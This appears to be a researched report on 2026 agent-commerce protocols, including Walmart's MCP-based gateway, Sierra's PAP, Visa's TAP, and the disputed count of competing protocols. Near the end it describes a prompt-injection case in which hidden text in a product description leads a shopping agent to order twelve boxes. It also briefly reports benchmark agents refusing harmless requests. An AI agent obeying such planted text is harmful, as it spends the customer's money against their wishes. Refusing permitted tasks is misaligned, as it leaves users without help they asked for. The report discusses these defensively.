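# The Agent-Commerce Protocols of May to October 2026 and Walmart's Choice of MCP

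## What an AI agent must do to buy something from a shop

Agent commerce is buying and selling in which an AI agent carries out some or all of the buyer's steps. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions for a person, such as searching a shop and placing an order. Agents and shops run on different companies' computers, so they need a protocol, a published set of shared rules for the messages they exchange. Several groups of companies released protocols for agent commerce in 2026, and commentators counted four competing ones between May and October. On October 21 the American retailer Walmart announced its own entry point for agents, the Walmart Agent Gateway, in *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026). The gateway uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a general protocol from the AI company Anthropic that lets an agent find and call the tools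 another system offers.

### One purchase in six steps

Suppose a customer asks an agent to restock detergent, paper towels and dishwasher tablets, and allows it to spend up to $50 without asking. The goods come to $62, so the agent needs the customer's approval to buy them. It must also find a shop and its products, identify itself and the customer to the shop, build the basket, place the order, pay, and handle delivery and any return.

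The search can fail at the shop's home page. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) sent two programs, both labelled as automated, to 555 business websites on September 30, 2026. Neither program could read the home page at 105 of the sites, including 29% of the retail sites. The sample leans towards large brands. The researchers also sent no unlabelled visitor for comparison, so the label may not have caused the failures. An agent that can read the site can still pick the wrong product, such as a refill pouch instead of a bottle.

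Next the shop needs to know which agent is calling, and for which customer. A guest can look at prices, but seeing the saved address and order history requires a login. The crudest solution is for the customer to give the agent their password, which lets the agent do everything the customer can. Sharing the password also muddles the records, because the customer's purchases and the agent's "appear together, without any differentiation", as Walmart complains in its announcement (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits*).

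OAuth, an established standard, lets a customer give an agent access to a shop account without sharing the password. The customer signs in on the shop's own page and approves limited access, such as reading past orders but not placing new ones. The shop then gives the agent a credential for that access alone. A program can still pose as a well-known agent, a problem that Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) addresses.

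To build the basket, the agent chooses sizes and quantities, checks stock and works out the total. A $62 basket is over the $50 limit, but the agent may not know whether a $47 basket will exceed it once tax and delivery are added. In October, De Valois-Franklin and colleagues also ran an automated check on 330 merchants, nearly all of them retailers. Public pages gave enough information to determine the full total at only 18. At another 178 they did not, usually because of tax and otherwise because of shipping, and the check was inconclusive for the rest. These figures probably understate how much shops disclose, because a later audit found that the check often marked terms as failing when the page did state them, and the software never opened a cart, where many shops show the tax. An agent may therefore learn the total only after it enters a delivery address.

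Placing the order commits the customer, so the agent has to stop and ask about the $62 first. The agent might order without asking, or the customer might reply after the detergent has sold out. If the connection drops while the order is being placed, the agent may not know whether it went through, and trying again could buy everything twice. Walmart gives $50 as an example of a limit a customer might set but, as Rijo points out, does not say whether it applies per order, per day or per month. If it applies per order, the agent could place two $31 orders without asking.

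To pay, the agent needs something that the shop will accept and that does little harm if it leaks. A payment token is a substitute for a card number that works only under set conditions, such as at one shop and for no more than $62. The payment can still fail, because banks and shops check for fraud using signals such as the device, the internet address and the pattern of clicks. According to Activant Capital's *Agentic Commerce (2/3)* (2026), when an agent does the buying, those signals either vanish or describe the agent instead of the customer, so an honest purchase resembles automated fraud. (Activant invests in companies that sell fraud detection for agents.) The bank may also want proof that the customer agreed to the purchase, which Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is designed to provide.

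After payment, someone has to track the parcel, notice that the paper towels are missing, and start a return before the deadline. Vague terms make this harder, as in De Valois-Franklin and colleagues' example of a policy that allows returns within 30 days but adds that exceptions apply. Software can read that policy but cannot determine from it whether an opened box of tablets qualifies. In their detailed study of four large merchants, the only record of the terms shown before purchase was the agent's own, which is weak evidence in a dispute. Angie Jones of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) argues that a system that can complete a payment but cannot explain or reverse it is not ready to act for people at scale.

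### Through the website or through an API

An agent can carry out these steps by operating the shop's website as a person would, or by calling an API, an interface that lets one program use another directly.

On the website, the agent loads a page and takes in a screenshot or a text description of the buttons and fields. It picks an action, such as clicking the search box, waits for the page to change, and looks again. It repeats this for every product and every line of the checkout form. With an API, the agent sends one request for detergent and gets back a list of products with prices and stock; another request puts an item in the basket. Pop-ups can't block the agent, because it doesn't have to click any buttons. But the shop has to build the API first. As Activant Capital notes, the website route needs no cooperation from the shop, which makes it the only option at the many small shops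 that will never build anything for agents.

Walmart's announcement calls browser shopping by agents "slow and error-prone". There is good evidence that it is slow. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025) tested agents on the same 91 tasks through different interfaces, using four simulated shops with 4,421 product offers. The results below are averages across four AI models from 2025.

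| | Web pages | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 291 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Model fees per task | $0.52 | $0.27 |
| Tasks completed | 57% | 62% |

The web agents took about 23 steps per task, which accounts for much of the delay. The two kinds of agent differed far less in tasks completed than in time taken. MCP had a clearer lead on filling baskets and checking out, though one model, GPT-4.1, completed all of those tasks through web pages. The web agents scored slightly higher than the MCP agents on loosely worded requests. MCP agents don't have to click through pages, but they can still misjudge what the customer wants. Steiner and colleagues found wrong products, wrong variants and overpriced offers among the MCP agents' answers.

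Real websites are harder for agents than simulated ones. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks, including purchases, on 144 live sites, and blocked the last request of each task so that no real order went through. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded on 33.3% of the tasks. Some agents ran into anti-bot systems or typed in ways no person does. Others refused harmless requests or stopped before the final step.

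Newer models have overtaken those eight, and the description "error-prone" is now dated. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the strongest agents performed about as well through the screen as through APIs. The paper's own comparison found gaps of four points or less, but it covered navigation and image-marking tasks, not shopping. The paper adds that efficiency may still differ. It probably does for shopping, since each extra page requires the agent to look and click again.

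Shops also try to keep bots out, and better models do not remove this obstacle. Shops may use a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to prove that the visitor is human, or require extra checks at login when a session looks unusual. These defences are meant to stop fraud and programs that copy prices or stock lists. They also catch authorised agents because, as Jones explains, a site can detect automated traffic but cannot reliably tell a customer's agent from a fraudster's bot. According to *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026), most websites use delivery networks capable of bot detection, and an automated browser may be blocked, have its requests limited, or receive different content from what people see.

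At three of the four large merchants that de Valois-Franklin and colleagues studied closely, the offer pages blocked openly automated programs but loaded in an ordinary browser that an AI assistant operated with a person present. The sessions also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of disclosing automation. If the pattern holds more widely, though, agents that disclose that they are automated perversely get less far than agents that do not.

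Some businesses refuse agents as a matter of policy. The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026) reported that Amazon blocks other companies' agents. The restaurant-booking service Resy has said that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. According to PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026), an agent in late October could fill a grocery cart and pay for it, but only if the retailer allowed it.

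### Why a shared protocol saves work

An API solves the problem for one shop. Another shop may use different names for the same things, list prices in a different format, and expect the delivery address at a different point in the order. Without a common protocol, each pair of agent and shop needs its own integration, so 10 agents and 1,000 shops need 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 integrations. If everyone adopts one protocol, each agent and each shop implements it once, for a total of 10 + 1,000 = 1,010 implementations. An eleventh agent would then need one implementation instead of 1,000 integrations.

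Rival protocols reduce the saving but do not eliminate it. If all 10 agents and all 1,000 shops implemented four protocols each, they would need 4,040 implementations, still less than half of 10,000. It is worse if they support different protocols, because an agent that supports only one cannot use it at a shop that supports only another.

The sum also holds only if the protocol specifies everything the two sides need to agree on, which MCP did not do in the experiment by Steiner and colleagues. All four shops used MCP, but each had its own function names and result format, so the agent had to work out the differences as it went.

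The saving exists only where shops adopt the protocol. In the September survey by de Valois-Franklin and colleagues, 28 of the 429 sites they could check published a profile for the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping protocol from Google and several retailers. Of those 28, 21 pointed to shops on a single hosted platform. Hosted platforms may therefore speed up adoption, because a company that runs the software for thousands of shops can implement a protocol once for all of them.

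### Protocols and personal agents by September 2026

Five of the protocols in this report existed by May 2026. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. In September 2025, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), and Google announced AP2. Visa introduced TAP in October 2025. *Under the Hood* (Handa and Gupta, 2026) presented UCP for Google on January 11, 2026.

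These protocols lacked a large base of consumers with agents that could shop for them. On September 8, 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, meaning one that acts for a single consumer across many businesses. Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026) called it one of the first mass-market agents from a major technology company. Earlier agents such as OpenClaw had appealed mainly to developers. Muse launched first in the United States, with a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). It has its own browser on a computer in Meta's cloud, so it can shop at sites that have built nothing for agents. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises that Muse checks with its user before it makes a purchase, and that it can pay through Stripe's Link service with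 a one-time-use card that hides the user's real card number. Meta's executives told Axios that too many requests for approval can lead people to approve by reflex. In Roberts' *AI agents are shopping like never before* (2026), Jorn Lambert, head of product at Mastercard, which sells payment tools for agents, called the moment "a bit of a turning point". Lambert said that industry leaders had expected a year earlier that MCP and ACP would be the pillars of agent commerce, but that mass-market agents such as Muse and OpenAI's Dots had already made that assumption out of date.

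## Which four protocols commentators counted, and when each appeared

The claim that four competing protocols appeared between May and October 2026 has no known author or accompanying list. In an October 22 article on Walmart's gateway, Rijo counts three items, all Walmart's own: Agent Profiles, the gateway and a set of terms for agents. Other writers list four protocols for agent commerce. The three such lists discussed below all include ACP, which dates from September 2025, so none of them can be a list of launches from May 2026 onwards.

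The launch dates do not support the claim either. Only one new protocol with several companies behind it turns up in those six months, the Personal Agent Protocol (PAP). The software company Sierra announced PAP, a standard for how personal agents sign in to businesses, on October 6. Two obscure protocols bring the number to three, or to two if one of them came out in the last days of April. The other launches were products, changes to older protocols, and an industry group.

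### The protocols in order of appearance

| Protocol | Announced | Sponsors | Step of the purchase | Specification and use | In the window? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | November 2024 | Anthropic | Any; it connects agents to tools | In use | No |
| ACP | September 2025 | OpenAI, Stripe | Basket, order and payment | Stable version April 17, 2026; scope narrowed in March 2026 | No |
| AP2 | September 16, 2025 | Google | Proof that the customer agreed to pay | Public, starting with version 0.1 | No |
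| TAP | October 2025 | Visa | Recognising the agent | Visa's gateway for merchants accepts it | No |
| UCP | January 11, 2026 | Google, Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target, Walmart | Search through to the finished order | In use at a minority of shops | No |
| OKX's Agent Payments Protocol | By May 4, 2026 | OKX | Payment | Open source | Borderline |
| Principal Agent Protocol | May 20, 2026 | Todd Baur | Passing authority from a person to agents | Draft, revised June 29 | Yes |
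| PAP | October 6, 2026 | Sierra, Meta and six others | Finding a business and signing in | Version 0.1 due later in October | Yes |

The exact dates for AP2 and UCP, and UCP's list of sponsors, come from Ecommerce Guide's comparison of the checkout and payment protocols.

Whether a protocol falls within the May to October window can depend on which of its dates is used. xpay's *ACP — Agentic Commerce Protocol* dates ACP's stable version to April 17, 2026, seven months after the first release and two weeks before the window opens. Sierra announced PAP before releasing its specification, and Neely (2026), in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, wrote on October 9 that version 0.1 was due later that month. PAP therefore falls within the window by announcement date, but by specification date only if Sierra kept to its schedule.

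Rijo (2026), in *Explaining UCP*, put the number of sites that had adopted UCP at just 26 in early September. The real total was probably much higher, since de Valois-Franklin and colleagues found 28 at the end of that month in a sample of a few hundred. ACP lost ground because its scope shrank. OpenAI had built it around Instant Checkout, a feature for buying inside a ChatGPT conversation, and in March 2026, as AAIF recounts, narrowed it to product discovery.

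### The three new protocols

PAP has by far the most backing of the three. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) lists eight developers: Sierra, Meta, Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. PAP covers only the early part of a purchase, so a shop that adopts it will still need another way to take orders and payment. According to Neely, the protocol sets out how an agent discovers a company, starts a session for a customer and signs in, and extensions for payments could follow.

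"Competing" is an odd word for these protocols, since several of PAP's developers also sponsor older ones. Shopify and Walmart helped develop UCP, and xpay names Stripe and Meta, along with OpenAI, as ACP's founding maintainers.

The Principal Agent Protocol shares its initials with PAP but is unrelated to it. Its only listed author is Todd Baur of Baur Software. *Principal Agent Protocol (PAP)* (Baur, 2026) describes a cryptographic protocol for transactions between agents that people control. The person at the top, called the principal, signs a mandate, which is a digital record of what an agent may do. The agent can pass authority to other agents through further mandates. The protocol also limits what agents reveal to each other and makes their sessions temporary. In the detergent example, the customer's agent might ask a second agent to compare prices without telling it the customer's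 address or order history.

Baur's design should be cheap to try because it uses only existing cryptographic methods and needs no central registry, digital token or trusted third party. But because it governs transactions between agents, a shop would presumably need its own agent to take part. The text is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Submission does not imply its approval. Baur revised the draft on June 29, and that version expires on December 31, 2026.

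The remaining protocol is the Agent Payments Protocol from OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Syndicate (2026), in a post dated May 4, described it as "launched this week". May 4 was a Monday, so the launch may have fallen at the end of April, just before the period this report covers. The protocol is open source and supports what Syndicate calls full autonomous agent commerce on Ethereum and Solana, two blockchains, which are shared ledgers on which people or their software can transfer digital currency without a bank. An agent using the protocol could in principle pay from a balance of such currency. The protocol would be of little use at a shop that takes only cards, which rules it out for most of the purchases described so far.

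OKX's protocol and Google's AP2 also share a full name, the Agent Payments Protocol. Because of this and the two protocols abbreviated to PAP, someone counting quickly could easily mistake two protocols for one.

### Launches that were not new protocols

Walmart's Agent Gateway does not count as a protocol, because it only gives access to Walmart and no other shop can adopt it. Walmart built the gateway on MCP, which other shops can adopt, but MCP is two years old. Everything-PR describes the gateway as an invite-only beta, so few agents could use it in October.

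Shopify's launches are of the same kind. On September 28, Shopify let browser agents check out at all its eligible merchants by extending its existing WebMCP tools, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Opens Store Checkouts to AI Agents* (2026). WebMCP lets a web page offer functions for an agent to call. Southern's *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents* (2026) reports that the buyer must confirm before the agent places the order. By October 18, Shopify had also added a buyer-approved checkout to Shop MCP, which searches a catalogue of more than a billion products, according to EconoTimes' *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents* (2026). These tools may matter more to shoppers than any new protocol of the period because they reach so many shops at once.

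The payment companies were busiest in June. UCP blog's *Agentic payments* (2026), from an unofficial site about UCP, reported that Visa brought its payment network into ChatGPT, Mastercard opened machine-to-machine payments, Adyen launched a product for merchants, and AP2 joined the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in without passwords. It called these "Four announcements in three weeks". None of the four was a new protocol. Because they fall between May and October, a careless retelling could have turned four announcements into four protocols, but there is no evidence that this happened.

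Adyen, a Dutch payments company, announced Adyen Agentic on June 16. Ecommerce Guide quotes the company calling it a "universal translator" across agent platforms and protocols, including UCP, AP2 and ACP. A shop connects to Adyen, which handles the differences between protocols. In the earlier example, 1,000 shops that each supported four protocols needed 4,000 implementations. With a single translator, the shops would need 1,000 connections and the translator would need four implementations.

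In Ecommerce Guide's comparison, the protocols differ more over which company keeps the payment credential and which one owns the order than over how agents read product listings. A translator that converts messages from one format to another doesn't resolve those two differences, so a shop that uses one still has to decide which arrangements it will accept, and it also comes to depend on the translator.

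Visa had launched a similar product, Intelligent Commerce Connect, in April. Mastercard's *The Rails for Agentic Commerce* explains that a merchant who integrates once can process agents' payments under TAP, UCP, ACP and other protocols. The same page dates American Express's developer kit for agent payments to April. Counting from April instead of May would add these two products but no protocols.

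PYMNTS's *Mastercard and Alchemy Partner to Enable Everyday Agentic Payments* (2026) reported on September 17 that Mastercard and Alchemy, a blockchain infrastructure company, would roll out a joint payment option that week.

Some announcements changed existing protocols. AP2 moved to the FIDO Alliance. Google also expanded UCP, adding a checkout for its Universal Cart, links to advertising and an international rollout, according to the UCP blog's *Agentic commerce protocols compared* (2026), updated in June. Such changes may create work for a shop, but they don't add another competing protocol.

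The Agentic Payments Alliance, founded in August 2026, is an industry group rather than a protocol. Such a group may later write or endorse a protocol, but its founding alone gives shops nothing to implement.

The total therefore depends heavily on what counts. Each row of the table below adds to the row above it.

| What counts | Launches added, May to October 2026 | Running total |
|---|---|---|
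| New protocols from several companies | PAP | 1 |
| New protocols from one company or author | Principal Agent Protocol; OKX's Agent Payments Protocol | 3 |
| Products for shops and payments | Visa in ChatGPT; Mastercard's machine-to-machine payments; Adyen Agentic; Mastercard and Alchemy's payment option; Shopify's checkout for browser agents; Shop MCP's checkout; Walmart's Agent Gateway | 10 |
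| Changes to older protocols | UCP's expansion; AP2's move to the FIDO Alliance | 12 |
| Industry groups | Agentic Payments Alliance | 13 |

None of these definitions gives four. PAP and any three of the products would make four, for example, but there are 35 such combinations and no reason to prefer one. The totals are also minimums. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, so a thorough search would probably find more protocols with a single author.

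### Why other counts differ

Published counts of agent-commerce protocols range from two to six, partly because they were made at different times. In October 2025, before UCP existed, VentureBeat counted three competing standards, AP2, ACP and TAP, all released within a few weeks of each other. After UCP launched, Activant Capital counted two competing protocols, ACP and UCP, but it looked only at how an agent connects to a merchant and treated identity and payments separately. Forrester, a research firm, also found companies focusing first on UCP and ACP, though they were adding support for other ways to identify agents and pay.

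Three sources each count four protocols, but their lists differ. Ivinco's *The Protocol Wars* (2026) names UCP, ACP, MCP and A2A, which is Google's protocol for communication between agents. *The Protocol Wars* presents them as competitors but calls the question of which will win a sideshow. *Agentic commerce standards, compared and tracked* names ACP, AP2, MCP and x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase for paying in stablecoins, which are digital currencies designed to hold a steady value. It describes the four as "complementary more than competing". State of AI, a site that summarises consulting firms' research, names UCP, ACP, Alibaba's ACTP, and a protocol for machine payments from Stripe, Tempo and Visa, and calls them "incompatible".

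Syndicate's count in May was five, including OKX's protocol and another from the blockchain world, AGTP. The UCP blog's comparison covers six.

| Source | Count | Protocols |
|---|---|---|
| Activant Capital | 2 | ACP, UCP |
| VentureBeat | 3 | AP2, ACP, TAP |
| Ivinco | 4 | UCP, ACP, MCP, A2A |
| *Agentic commerce standards, compared and tracked* | 4 | ACP, AP2, MCP, x402 |
| State of AI | 4 | UCP, ACP, ACTP, machine payments |
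| Syndicate | 5 | Includes AGTP and OKX's protocol |
| UCP blog | 6 | UCP, ACP, AP2, x402, MCP, A2A |

The three lists of four contain eight different protocols in total, and only ACP is on all three. None includes PAP, the only widely backed protocol from the period. "Four protocols" may be a phrase that circulated in 2026 and that people later applied to the wrong months, but that is a guess.

Commentators disagree most about whether to count protocols that do different jobs. AAIF explains that UCP can run over MCP or A2A, and AP2's site describes AP2 as an extension for the same two. A shop might therefore use MCP to carry messages, UCP to define what they contain about the basket, and AP2 to show that the customer agreed to pay. Ivinco would count UCP and MCP as two competitors, although the shop uses them together. Stripe's *Machine payments and the protocols behind agentic commerce*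 divides the work similarly, with MCP for finding tools, UCP for checkout, and x402 and another protocol for machine payments. Stripe co-created ACP, so its choice of UCP as the checkout example is a little surprising.

Commentators who sort the protocols by job do not agree on a number either. The UCP blog places its six protocols on four layers. GoDataFeed, which sells product-data services to shops, counts five layers and says that several of the names in circulation are not commerce protocols. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) also describes a stack of protocols rather than a single standards war, and advises merchants not to wait for one winner. In all three accounts, there is less competition than the long list of acronyms suggests. Protocols that do the same job can still compete, as ACP and UCP do at checkout.

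Having more protocols creates problems even where they do not compete directly. Handa (2026), in September slides on UCP, argued that fragmentation makes agents hard to train, because a model has to learn many custom ways of shopping and acts less consistently as a result. Handa was presenting Google's own protocol as the remedy, but other AI companies seem to share the concern. On November 23, PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported that industry rivals were working together on protocols that would let their agents communicate.

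## How an agent identifies itself and its customer to a shop

When an agent asks a shop for a customer's past orders, the shop needs to know which agent is calling, which customer it serves, and what that customer has allowed. Knowing one of these does not tell the shop the others. A well-known agent may be taking instructions from a thief who has broken into the customer's account with the agent's maker. An agent acting for the right customer may be allowed to read past orders but not to buy anything. A customer can also give an unknown program complete access, for example by sharing a password.

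PAP mainly covers the customer and the permission, while Visa's TAP mainly covers the agent. *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026), published by poppy.md, an independent site that tracks PAP, makes the same division but rates the overlap as high because PAP also requires the agent to identify itself.

### A PAP session step by step

Sierra announced PAP on October 6, 2026, and published draft 0.1 on October 9. Its sponsors call it "Poppy," a name that also appears in its files.

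The agent starts by reading one of those files, `poppy.json`, which a company keeps at a fixed place on its own website. The Personal Agent Protocol website gives a sample for a fictional clothing shop, Manzanita Supply. This is a shortened version, with descriptions in place of two addresses:

```json
{
  "protocol_version": "0.1",
  "organization": { "domain": "manzanitasupply.example" },
  "auth": {
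    "issuer": "(address of the sign-in server)",
    "direct": { "scopes": ["poppy:read", "poppy:write"] }
  },
  "agent": {
    "protocols": [
      { "type": "poppy", "endpoint": "(address of the shop's own agent)" }
    ]
  }
}
```

The `issuer` is the server that handles sign-in, and the `scopes` are the kinds of access a customer can grant. The last part specifies where the visiting agent can talk to the shop's own AI agent. A shop that offers an API or an MCP server can list that too.

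The agent then fetches a second file, from the sign-in server, and checks that it lists Manzanita's domain. Without this check, a copycat shop could point to the real shop's sign-in server, and the agent might give the copycat access that the customer meant for the real shop. The check does not help if the copycat runs its own sign-in server, so the agent still has to start from the right website.

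Next the agent can open a session as a guest, which is enough to check whether the detergent is in stock or ask about returns. The agent still identifies itself while the customer is signed out. *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes a toolkit from the software company Datalayer that implements draft 0.1. In this toolkit, the agent signs a statement of who it is with its own cryptographic keys. The customer has a different ID at each shop, so two shops cannot compare IDs to find out that they share a customer.

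During a session, the agent attaches a short-lived token, a piece of signed data, to its requests. An ordinary token works for anyone who holds it, so Charles's toolkit uses DPoP, an existing addition to OAuth. API Evangelist's *DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession)* explains that DPoP ties the token to a secret key, which the agent keeps and uses to sign a proof with each request. Someone who steals the token but not the key cannot use the token. The toolkit creates a new proof even when it retries a failed request.

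If the task needs the customer's account, the customer signs in on the shop's own page through OAuth, which is nearly two decades old (Flanagan, 2026). *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* reports that the IETF group in charge of OAuth spent a series of meetings in September examining whether some of its old assumptions still hold now that software agents act with less direct human involvement. Because PAP uses OAuth, any weakness that the group finds will also affect PAP.

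A company may also let the agent sign in on the customer's behalf, for example with an email address and password. Unlike with earlier password sharing, the company has to allow this and can restrict what this type of sign-in gives access to. Charles's toolkit also keeps the password away from the AI model, so the model cannot repeat it by accident.

The customer chooses whether the agent may view the account, make changes, or both. This access lasts until the customer or the shop revokes it, so an agent that signs in to buy detergent in October could still have access the following spring.

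From then on, the same session covers the shop's APIs, its own agent and its website. On the website, the agent's browser proves which session it belongs to, and the shop sets a cookie, a small piece of data that lets it recognise the browser on later pages. The shop can then apply the customer's permissions to every page, so an agent with read-only access should not be able to place an order by clicking the button on the website. Checking permissions on the website probably takes a shop much more work than publishing the file, because the site has to check them wherever a customer can change something.

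In conversations, both sides disclose whether a person or an AI is speaking. In Charles's toolkit, the messages are also idempotent, meaning that sending the same one twice has the same effect as sending it once. This guards against the duplicate orders described earlier, but only if the agent orders through a conversation.

In the jacket example on the Personal Agent Protocol website, a customer's agent, Atlas, asks Manzanita's agent about returning a jacket that isn't warm enough. The customer signs in only when Manzanita needs to see the order. Because the session carries over from guest to customer, Manzanita can treat the question and the return as one visit, and Atlas does not have to explain the problem again.

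### Whether write access can express a $50 limit

Write access under draft 0.1 covers a basket of any size, including the $62 one, and the agent has no standard field for telling the shop about the customer's $50 limit. poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026) lists finer permissions, payments and push notifications among the things the draft does not cover. Read-only access would prevent overspending only by preventing all purchases.

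The customer can tell the agent the limit and rely on the agent to stop there. This may work most of the time, but the shop can't tell when it fails. If the agent forgets the limit or leaves out the delivery charge, the order looks like any other.

The shop can instead ask for approval. The Personal Agent Protocol website gives the example of a hotel that lets any agent search for rooms but requires the user's approval to book one. A shop with such a rule would ask the customer to approve the $62 basket, but it would also interrupt them over a $40 basket, which they had already said was fine.

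Charles's toolkit has a more exact form of approval, through an extension named Operations. The shop proposes an action, the customer approves that exact version, and the agent confirms. If the price of the dishwasher tablets then rose by $2, the shop would presumably have to propose a new version for the customer to approve. This protects the customer well against last-minute changes, but it still covers one order at a time and does not set a standing limit. It's also unclear how many shops will support Operations. The Personal Agent Protocol website lists payments, push notifications and interactive elements as possible extensions, but not Operations.

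The draft also omits payment and push notifications. It leaves payment to other protocols, where a mandate could record the $50 limit. Without push notifications, a shop has no standard way to alert the agent after the conversation ends, so the agent has to check back to learn, for example, that the paper towels sold out that evening.

### Version 1.0 and its first users

PAP went through four drafts in a month, according to Lane's *Poppy Arrived Through The Platforms* (2026). Sierra then announced version 1.0 on November 13, as reported in PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a detailed post on a Korean developer forum.

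Version 1.0 fills part of the gap in permissions by letting a company define its own. The specification's sample file has separate permissions for viewing orders, changing or returning them, saved addresses, and using the website while signed in. Each has a plain description, and some include hints about whether the agent could make changes that can't be undone. A customer could let the agent return the wrong tablets without letting it edit saved addresses.

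These permissions cover kinds of action, though, not amounts such as a spending limit. A shop could presumably define a permission for "orders up to $50", but it would have to choose and enforce the amounts itself, and another shop might set the limit at $100 or not offer such a permission. Signed approvals, and payments tied to an approval, are still on the roadmap.

The new version also lets an industry add features without changing the core protocol. Shopify helped to write the first such extension, for commerce.

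PyTorchKR describes what the early adopters were doing in mid-November:

| Company | Use of PAP |
|---|---|
| Meta | Muse looks for a `poppy.json` file first on every site it visits |
| Shopify | Publishes the file automatically for every shop it hosts |
| Mercury, a banking service | Agents can check balances, sort spending and request transfers, subject to the account's approval rules |
| Turkish Airlines | Agents can look up fares, flights and bookings; buying a ticket inside the conversation is still in development |
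| Synchrony, a consumer lender | Exploring how agents could find products that suit a customer's budget |

The first two rows matter most for shopping. Within six weeks of the announcement, PAP had a widely available agent that looks for the file and a very large number of shops that publish it, with no work by the merchants. UCP is nine months older but had reached only a small minority of the sites in the September survey by de Valois-Franklin and colleagues.

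But an agent may not be able to use a published file. On November 17, PyTorchKR looked at the files of three Shopify shops and Mercury. All four used the format of draft 0.4, which an agent that supports only version 1.0 cannot read. Four files are a small sample, and the companies had had only a few days to update them, but these were the same shops that were supposed to give version 1.0 its reach.

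PAP gained supporters faster than users. On October 9 Sierra added 35 design partners, including OpenAI, Mastercard, Cloudflare and Visa, which has its own protocol, TAP. Another 60 joined with version 1.0, bringing the total to more than 100. Design partners do not have to use PAP. Sierra presented three businesses as live examples, but one of them, Synchrony, had not yet launched anything. Anthropic, Google and Amazon were not on the lists that poppy.md checked on October 11.

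PAP also has a direct rival, the Personal Agent Consent & Trust Protocol (PACT), which Decagon and Instinct launched on the same day as Sierra's announcement. According to poppy.md, PACT addresses the same problem of consent. Instinct also helped to develop PAP. PACT brings the number of new protocols launched between May and October to four, if OKX's borderline launch counts: PAP, PACT, the Principal Agent Protocol and OKX's protocol. Commentators also counted four, but their published lists of four include none of these, so the match is probably a coincidence.

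### How TAP lets a shop recognise an agent

A program that visits a website normally gives its name in a header, a line of text sent with the request. Any program can write any name there, so a shop can't tell from the name alone whether a visitor calling itself Muse is really a fraudster's bot.

Web Bot Auth identifies a bot by a signature instead of a name. The bot's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret, and publishes the public key at a fixed place on the web (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*). The bot signs each request with the private key, and a website can check the signature with the public key. A bot without the private key cannot produce a valid signature, whatever name it uses.

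TAP likewise proves an agent's identity on each request, according to poppy.md. Visa developed it with Cloudflare, which runs a large network that delivers web pages and screens out bots. *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Stripe, Shopify and Worldpay had joined by June.

A signing scheme for shops could work as follows. A registry approves an agent and records its public key. When the agent wants to open the detergent page, it puts together a short text containing:

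- the shop's domain and the path of the page
- the time of signing and an expiry time
- a random value for this request only, known as a nonce
- the identifier of the agent's key
- a tag that states what the signature is for

The agent signs this text with its private key and sends the signature with the request. The shop uses the identifier to look up the agent's public key in the registry, rebuilds the text from the request it received, and checks the signature against that text. If anyone has changed even one character, the check fails. A delivery network such as Cloudflare's can do this for the shop before the request reaches the shop's own computers.

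Suppose a thief copies the whole signed request and sends it again. The signature fails at a different shop because the domain no longer matches. After the expiry time, the original shop rejects the request as too old. If the thief sends it to the same shop before then, the domain and time are still valid, but the shop can reject the copy because it has already seen the nonce. To do this, the shop has to keep a record of recent nonces. Otherwise, it will accept copies until the expiry time.

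The signed text does not include the basket or the total. The usual encryption between the agent and the shop protects them in transit, but the signature alone does not prove that the agent asked for two bottles of detergent rather than twelve.

TAP could reduce the disadvantage, described earlier, that agents face when they disclose that they are automated, because a shop has less reason to block an agent it can verify. But the shop has to choose to admit verified agents, and a business that refuses agents as a matter of policy will still refuse signed ones.

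### Where the two protocols fail

| | PAP | TAP |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent is calling? | The agent proves that it holds its own key; each company decides which agents to allow | The shop checks the agent's signature against a registered key |
| Which customer does it serve? | The customer signs in to an account at the shop | Outside its main job, which is to identify the agent |
| What has the customer allowed? | Read or write access in draft 0.1; permissions defined by the company in 1.0 | Left open, according to poppy.md |
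| What stops a stolen credential or copied request? | A fresh proof with each request | An expiry time and a nonce, in a scheme like the one above |

Neither protocol protects a customer whose genuine agent has been misled. Suppose a seller uses hidden text in a product description to tell AI agents that the customer wants twelve boxes of tablets, and the agent orders twelve as a result. Its TAP signature is valid because the agent sent the request, and its PAP session is valid because the customer signed in and granted write access. The shop has checked everything it can and has no reason to refuse the order.

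Narrow permissions limit the damage. For example, the same trick fails against an agent with read-only access. Asking the customer to approve the exact order would also expose the twelve boxes, if the customer reads the request before agreeing.

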